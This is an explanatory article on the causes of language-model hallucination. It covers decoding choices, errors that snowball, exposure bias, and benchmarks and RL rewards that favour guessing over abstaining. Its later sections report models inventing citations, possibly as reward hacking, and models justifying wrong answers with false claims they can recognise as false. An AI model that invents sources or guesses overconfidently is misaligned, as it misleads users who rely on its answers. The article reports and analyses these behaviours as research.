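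If the model is calibrated, A is right on 60% of such questions, B on 30% and C on 10%. Sampling at temperature 1 then gives a right answer 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), and greedy decoding 60% of the time. Greedy decoding still gets 40% of the questions wrong, and it removes the variation between answers that can reveal the model's uncertainty. With greedy decoding, DeepSeek-V3 would probably have given the same wrong birthday three times instead of three different ones.

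### Greedy decoding against top-p sampling

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) measured the difference in five base models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. The models continued about 16,000 opening sentences, some true and some false, each with a matching Wikipedia article. A program picked out the names, dates and similar items in each continuation and computed the share that did not appear in the article. The table shows results for three of the models after true openings.

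| Parameters | Items not in the article, greedy | Items not in the article, top-p 0.9 | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.6% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 39.9% | 52.4% | 33.1% | 0.2% |
| 530 billion | 20.9% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 0.1% |

Greedy decoding had the lower error rate at every model size, by 12 to 15 percentage points. But after an opening about lung cancer, the largest model kept repeating one sentence about the number of new cases. Repetitive text makes fewer distinct claims that could be wrong, which may explain part of greedy decoding's advantage.

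Errors also remained under greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. The largest model named Gayle Forman as the author of the novel behind the film *The Best of Me*. The author is Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. The model gave the wrong name the highest probability, and no decoding setting can correct that ranking.

Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does most harm late in a sentence. Almost anything can follow "Samuel Witwer's", but few words can truthfully follow "Samuel Witwer's father is a". They therefore lowered p as each sentence went on:

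p at token t = the larger of ω and p × λ^(t−1)

When p and λ are 0.9 and the floor ω is 0.3, the setting falls from 0.9 at the first token to 0.59 at the fifth, reaches the floor at the twelfth, and returns to 0.9 when a new sentence begins. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, this rule gave an error rate of 42.1%, close to that of greedy decoding, and cut repetition from 33.1% to 7.1%. *REAL Sampling* (2024) later reported a sampling method that was slightly more factual than greedy decoding.

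### Temperature in current models

Temperature makes much less difference in recent tests of assistants. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) ran four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B, on 1,094 questions about little-known facts, at temperatures of 0 and 1. The rate of complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rate was 15.8% at temperature 0 and 16.0% at temperature 1.

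A larger study had models answer questions from supplied documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared four temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A temperature of 0 gave the best accuracy in 60% of them, well above the 25% expected if temperature made no difference, but the gains were usually small. With documents of about 32,000 tokens, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, although Llama 3.1 405B had a gap of almost 8. The best and worst models differed by more than 70 points.

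In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, but the study used only questions each model had already answered correctly. Small models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases. This does not necessarily contradict the point above, because randomness can only do harm on such questions, as in the table's column where A is right. The study left out the questions on which a random choice might have replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

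The effect may be small partly because post-training leaves most of the probability on a single answer. If a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.98, greedy decoding and sampling will nearly always produce the same answer. In that case, random choice is a minor cause of factual errors in these models, and the larger question is why the wrong answer has the highest probability.

### Is 9677 a prime number?

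A token can also cause later errors, because the model continues from it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It answered "No" and explained that 9677 is 13 × 745. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said that it is not.

Snowballing occurs when a model makes further false statements to fit an earlier false one. Zhang and colleagues expected it on questions where the model answers before explaining, and where finding the answer takes more steps than a transformer can perform in computing one token. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, did so 98.4% of the time, so their explanations usually had to justify answers they had not worked out.

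They wrote three sets of 500 questions:

- Is this number prime? All the numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
- Did a US senator ever represent a given state and attend a given college? The answer was always no.
- Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one city to another? The answer was always no.

The models supported each wrong answer with a specific claim, such as a pair of factors, a senator's name or a flight. The researchers then asked the same model in a new conversation whether that claim was true. Zhang and colleagues added the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in a longer 2024 version of the paper. All the models used greedy decoding.

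| Questions | Wrong answers: ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | False claims recognised: ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8% | 74.8% | 49.6% | 36.9% | 92.5% | 86.7% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 87.0% | 53.0% | 64.1% | 74.3% | 97.0% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 88.4% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |

On average, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims and Llama 2 recognised 94%. The paper reports 67% for ChatGPT, but the corrected average is 66%, because 98 of 153 senator claims is 64.1%, not 68.6% as printed.

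The prime numbers are the weakest part of this evidence. Only about 11% of the whole numbers in that range are prime, so "no" is a sensible guess for a model that can't do the calculation. "No" is also the right answer whenever the model is asked whether a prime is divisible by a factor it proposed. A habit of answering "no" would therefore produce both the original error and the apparent recognition of it. That habit can't explain the other two sets, where the models first said "yes" and then rejected the flight or the senator they had named.

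Changing the prompt gives better evidence that answering too early caused the errors. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", so that the reasoning came before the answer, GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9% and ChatGPT's from 60.1% to 9.4%. Both models could therefore answer most of the questions. But Llama 2 did worse on the prime number questions with the new prompt, and when each question combined three of the old ones, both GPT models were wrong more than half the time even with step-by-step reasoning.

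Changing the decoding rule did not help. GPT-4's average error rate stayed between 81% and 84% at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 0.9. Beam search, which could in principle drop a partial answer that began badly, left Llama 2's average error rate at 66.7%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that published text is part of the cause. Writers correct their drafts before publishing, so a model seldom trains on text in which someone makes a mistake, notices it and starts again. In Sun and colleagues' terms, a wrong answer in the context strengthens the association with further text that supports it.

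### Training on correct text, writing from one's own

Zhang and colleagues think snowballing probably results from exposure bias. The model trained only on correct preceding text, so it has had no practice continuing from its own mistakes.

Wang and Sennrich tested whether this lack of practice contributes to hallucination in translation. They trained Transformers on German–English medical text, then had them translate text about computing and law, passages from the Koran, and subtitles. The results could be very poor. For example, a line from the Koran, "So hearken not to those who deny", came out as "Do not drive or use machines". The first two words are a reasonable start, but the rest resembles the medical text used in training.

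To reduce exposure bias, they continued training with a different objective, minimum risk training. The model writes four translations of each sentence, and a program compares each one with the reference translation. Training then lowers the expected penalty:

risk = Σ (probability of the translation) × (1 − its BLEU score)

The four candidates' probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Training now penalizes a translation that starts badly and continues badly, because the model is learning from its own output. Two native German speakers judged 500 translations from each model on the unfamiliar subjects and counted those that were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

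| Training | Hallucinations, unfamiliar subjects | Hallucinations, medical text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35% | 2% |
| Standard, then minimum risk | 29% | Not reported |
| Standard with label smoothing | 33% | 1% |
| Standard with label smoothing, then minimum risk | 26% | Not reported |

The reductions were statistically significant, but about four fifths of the hallucinations remained, so exposure bias can be only part of the explanation. Some of the reduction might also come from other differences between minimum risk training and standard training, such as scoring whole sentences instead of single tokens.

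The models' probabilities support the explanation more directly. Wang and Sennrich paired each correct translation with a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar subjects, the standard model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only at the first few tokens. After that, it gave the tokens of both sentences about the same probability. A translation that went wrong at the start would therefore incur almost no penalty for continuing in the same way. Minimum risk training widened the gap in probability between the two sentences.

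This also explains why hallucinations from the two standard models unexpectedly rose from 27–28% to 37–39% when the system kept 50 partial translations during search instead of one. A wider search finds text that is more probable as a whole, and here more of that text was unrelated to the source.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has a more general argument that errors must build up. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposes that every token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. For an answer of n tokens,

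P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, the probability that a 100-token answer is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. LeCun's slide calls language models that write one token at a time "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

| Error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
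|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The arithmetic is right, but the argument's assumptions are disputed. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

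The argument also barely applies to many of these errors. A wrong birthday is only a few tokens long, and the model gets it wrong because it never learned the date, so shortening the answer would not help.

### Are the errors independent?

For any text, the probability that every token is right is a product:

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

where eₜ is the chance of a first error at token t, given that everything before it is right. LeCun's formula follows if all these chances are equal. In practice they vary a great deal. After "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of", there is little doubt about the next word, whereas the first digit of an unfamiliar date is mostly a guess.

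Correct text can also make later errors less likely. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models were better at predicting the last digit of an arithmetic answer when the earlier digits were correct. If eₜ keeps shrinking as a correct text grows, the product need not approach zero.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that errors are concentrated in a small number of key tokens. With k key tokens in a text of n,

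P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The reply helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Suppose a 100-token answer has ten key tokens with an error rate of 10% each, and the other 90 are always right. The average error rate is still 1%, and the probability of a correct answer is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, slightly worse than LeCun's 0.37. If a 1,000-token answer also has only ten key tokens, its probability of being correct is still 0.35, whereas it would be 0.00004 if every token had a 1% error rate. Such slow growth is plausible for an essay developing one idea, but less so for a biography with a new date in every line.

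### Can a model recover?

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) agrees with LeCun and argues that a model cannot undo an early error on its own. A model writing one token after another can't delete what it has written, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. For most purposes, an answer that ends correctly is correct. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 correct itself this way only occasionally.

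In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how earlier errors affect later ones. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right. Yet when the models answered directly, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, half of the runs would still have been free of mistakes after about 69 turns.

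The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the next step was wrong. Because the length of the history stayed the same, this is good causal evidence that errors lead to more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history contained no errors, but they too got worse as the errors increased.

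Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning to write out their thinking before they answer. Unlike ordinary models, Qwen3's reasoning versions had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning may reward getting the task right over continuing the text in the same style, which would also reduce exposure bias, since the model trains on its own output. The second is that the models may ignore their earlier answers, because their written reasoning did not refer back to them. Removing the earlier history helped ordinary models too, which favours the second explanation. If it is right, the models avoided the influence of old errors without correcting them.

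The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tested this way failed beyond six. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate and never corrected one, that rate would be about 1 in 10,000 steps by LeCun's formula (0.8 = (1 − e)²¹⁷⁶). Either the error rate is tiny or the model corrects some of its mistakes, and we can't tell which from this result. Either way, a 1% error rate per token is far too high for this task.

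Addition is a favourable test, however, because a model can check a sum by doing it again. Rechecking a date that it recalls unreliably may only produce the same wrong date. Written reasoning can also introduce new errors. In one step-by-step answer about flights, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had two, then planned a route using the invented one. GPT-4 still got 58 questions wrong with step-by-step reasoning, and 55 of those answers included a false claim that it could identify as false when shown the claim separately.

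The same problem arises when several models work in sequence, each building on the previous one's text. *The Hallucination Snowball* found that errors became harder to detect at each stage of such a pipeline. The strongest model in the study, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, detected 87% of them at the first stage, and the researchers project that it would detect only 60% to 65% at the fourth. Checking the text only at the end left 58.4% of the hallucinations in place, which was barely better than not checking it. Using the same checking tools between stages left 16.2%.

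## SimpleQA and tests that reward guessing

A model that is still unsure after reasoning can avoid a false statement only by abstaining. Most tests that developers use to compare models discourage abstaining because they score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues show the effect by testing two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. One question is about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

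| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right, as a share of the questions it answered | 43% | 21% |
| Score if wrong answers cost nothing | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score if each wrong answer costs one point | −4.8 | −56.2 |

Accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right, is 4.6 percentage points higher for o4-mini, but o4-mini also gives 56 more wrong answers per 100 questions. The ranking reverses if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points (4.6/56). With a penalty of one point, both models score below zero, so a program that always abstained would beat them.

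### Why a guess beats an abstention

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong scoring. Suppose a question has a finite number of possible answers and at least one of them is right. A right answer scores 1, and everything else scores 0, including every way of saying "I don't know". The test-taker doesn't know which answers are right but has some probability for each. These probabilities satisfy

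Σ P(answer r is right) ≥ 1

If the probabilities of a finite set of possible answers add up to 1, at least one answer has a probability above zero. The expected score for giving that answer is its probability of being right, which is higher than the zero for abstaining. A model with no information about someone's birthday should therefore guess a date, for an expected score of 1/365. If a question has no right answer, a guess scores zero, the same as abstaining.

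A penalty changes the decision. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > L/(1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

An examiner can get the same result without penalties by giving partial credit, t, for an abstention. The model should then answer when p is above t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t changes the scores for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer from 1, t and 0 to 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is the penalty rule with L = t/(1 − t).

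### Ten popular benchmarks

To find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025.

| Benchmark | Task | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA | Multiple-choice exam questions | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR | Reasoning problems | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | None |
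| IFEval | Following detailed instructions | None intended |
| SWE-bench | Fixing real software faults | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from dozens of fields | None |
| WildBench | Real conversations with users | A little |

Even WildBench may favour a hallucination over an admission that the model doesn't know, because its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors. Humanity's Last Exam also reports the gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy, but this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence has a perfect calibration score.

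The review shows how these benchmarks score answers. It is weaker evidence of how much the benchmarks influence developers, although Google and OpenAI have published results on many of them. Some tests give credit for abstaining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests can't outweigh the rest.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The proposed remedy is an "open rubric", which includes the scoring for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the question itself. Most penalties apply only after the model has answered, so the model can't take them into account.

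Stating the scoring rule in the prompt put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini. When the prompt said that only right answers would earn credit and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose 5.8 points to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini answered another 61.7% of the questions, but fewer than one in ten of these extra answers were right, so it had been abstaining on questions it was unlikely to get right.

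In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues asked whether each scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In this method, the model answers a question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. Each cell in the table shows the model's average score without this check, followed by its average score with it.

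| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

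The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. The check reduced this share from 28% to 9% for Gemini and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at the first column would reject the check. With the rule stated, the check improved every score.

The third column is less convincing than the fourth because its small gains come from a different method. A consistency check is useless when the prompt forbids abstaining, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

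Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both penalties. This means that fewer than 75% of their answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. For example, a model that gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40 scores −40 at a penalty of 9 (50 − 9 × 10). The negative scores are direct evidence of overconfidence, because the prompt stated the penalty for an error.

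### From test scores to training

The proof shows which answers maximise a score, but test scores can cause hallucination only if they affect how developers train or choose models. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores have this effect but do not test the claim. The closest evidence comes from post-training, where a reward is used in place of a test score.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that post-training improved GPT-4's results on measures of factuality but made it less calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the base model had been well calibrated. Post-training changed many things at once, so comparing the model before and after can't show which change was responsible.

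Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the third, which had also been through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of accepted and rejected replies. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that pretraining and instruction tuning favour calibration because they fit probabilities to text, while DPO and common forms of reinforcement learning push probability towards whatever earns more reward. A further round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning restored calibration in a Qwen3 model.

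The size of this effect is uncertain. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in a chat format, so the format might account for some of the miscalibration. Poor calibration is also different from guessing, because a perfectly calibrated model can still answer every question.

### Unanswerable maths problems

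Reinforcement learning for reasoning often scores answers the same way an accuracy test does. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this reward affects abstention.

The researchers trained four open models, with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, including maths problems from which another model had removed essential information. In one problem, a number has been erased from a list of consecutive integers, and the model has to find it from the average of the remaining numbers. Many answers fit, because the problem doesn't include the list's starting number or length.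 A model trained in the standard way assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

All four models abstained less after training. On one set of unanswerable maths problems, the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after. Shi and colleagues call this decline the "hallucination tax".

They repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares the models after standard training and after training on this mixture.

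| Model | Abstained on altered maths problems | Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

This is good causal evidence that the reward affects guessing, because the two training runs differed only in a tenth of the problems and in what earned the reward on them. The result is consistent with the reinforcement learning experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which the reward for abstaining determined how the model responded to unfamiliar questions. The smallest model abstained reliably only once the training mixture contained 30% unanswerable problems.

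The factual results are harder to interpret because none of the factual questions, such as "Where are all aliens located?", has an answer. Abstaining is always right on these questions, so a model that said "I don't know" to every one would score 100%. Needless abstentions may also account for some of the drop in maths accuracy, which reached 10 points on one 40-question test.

### Invented citations

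Outside researchers rarely know what developers rewarded when training an assistant. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, therefore looked for signs of an incentive in models' behaviour. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. If training rewards answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources, a model can earn the reward by inventing them.

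Naboulsi published the predictions and the analysis plan before querying any model. The study has 900 questions about US court cases, scientific papers and medical research, in three equal groups. Each question concerns a well-known work, a real work with few citations, or a work that doesn't exist. The twelve open models tested were three base models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters and three successive post-trained versions of each.

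The obscure works were meant to distinguish an inability to recall references from an incentive to invent them. A model probably can't recall a reference to an obscure work, and it can't recall one that doesn't exist, so if inability alone caused invention, it should behave similarly in both cases. Naboulsi predicted that an incentive would instead make post-training increase invention most steeply for the obscure works. The prediction is debatable, because a reward for looking well sourced could encourage invention just as much when no source exists.

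On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage. The rise was predicted to be steeper for obscure works than for well-known ones, but it was about the same for both. After Naboulsi added three more models, the estimated rise was slightly steeper for well-known works.

Two details weaken the case for blaming reinforcement learning in particular. First, most of the rise had already occurred by the end of instruction tuning, which uses no reward. Fine-tuning on references the model had never learned might produce the same result. Second, base models rarely cited anything. One gave a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for its final version, so it had few chances to invent one.

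The clearest result came from changing the prompt while keeping the models the same. The table shows the estimated share of answers with an invented citation.

| Models | Plain question | Question that asks for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the post-trained models' rate only to about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. The fall in base models is less reliable, because the rate for a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. The rate in post-trained models also rose partly because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fake one. If each citation independently has a 30% chance of being invented, an answer with three has a 66% chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.7³).

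Naboulsi then trained a simple program to choose between answers using only surface features, such as the number of citations and their format. It chose the post-trained model's answer over the base model's in 86% of pairs, but only 52% of the time when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward that counted sources without checking them would therefore give higher scores to models that invent more sources.

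A classifier trained on the internal activity of one 8-billion-parameter model also ranked an invented citation as more suspect than a real one 89% of the time. The model therefore had some information about which citations were false while it was writing them, which is hard to explain by inability alone.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. Post-trained models follow instructions more readily, and a model that tries to supply two citations but can't recall any will invent them even if no reward ever encouraged it. Separating these explanations would require changing the reward during training. The measurements are also rough, since an automated judge caught 78% of the invented citations in a sample that one person had labelled by hand.

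### Objections

Users may dislike abstention. GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63% of SimpleQA questions, and a person who wants a starting point for a search may prefer a guess. Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm from an error depends on the situation, and contrast an invented meaning for an abbreviation with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. That supports testing models at several penalties for wrong answers, since no single penalty suits everybody. Research on users would be needed to establish how often they want an answer anyway.

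People almost never state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so ordinary tests are more realistic in this respect, as Kalai and colleagues concede. A company that builds a product on a model could put the penalty in the model's standing instructions so that users wouldn't have to. But a model could learn to respect stated penalties and still guess when the prompt doesn't include one. The experiment with four models did not test for this.

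Right-or-wrong tests put pressure on developers to build models that guess, but it is hard to argue that they force developers to do so or make hallucination unavoidable. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scores lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, and Shi and colleagues restored most abstention by changing a tenth of the training problems. Resisting the pressure can lower a model's score, however. In the experiment with four models, the consistency check reduced accuracy by between 3 and 13 points, which could decide a model's place on a leaderboard.

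### Accuracy and wrong answers in late 2026

A newer benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), penalizes wrong answers. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and ranges from −100 to 100. Abstaining does not lower the score.

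The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", with an unusual definition:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Calculated from the SimpleQA results, it is 25% for GPT-5-mini and 97% for o4-mini. A model that got 95 questions right and 5 wrong would have a rate of 100%, although only 5% of its answers were false.

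In the October 2026 edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. The remaining values in the table come from arithmetic on the rounded figures that the company publishes.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | About 59% |
| Wrong | About 22% | About 5% |
| Partial or not attempted | About 10% | About 37% |
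| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | About 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice if a wrong answer loses less than about half as many points as a right answer gains, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better if a wrong answer loses more than that. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, which implies that it gets fewer than half of the questions right.

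These results are a clear improvement. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the new scores understate the progress. Scores on the public and private questions are nearly identical across 86 models, so memorising the published questions probably doesn't explain the gains.

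The company's general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, now gives some weight to abstention. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, reports that in version 5.0 accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total score and the "non-hallucination rate" for 5%. If the non-hallucination rate is 100% minus the hallucination rate, extra guesses would raise the score of a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results only if more than about 58% of them were right.

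But the definition of the rate can also penalise a right answer. If Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of abstaining, it would still have 22 wrong answers, but out of 31 failures instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%. The higher rate would lower its index score by 0.11 points, slightly more than the 0.10 points it would gain for accuracy.
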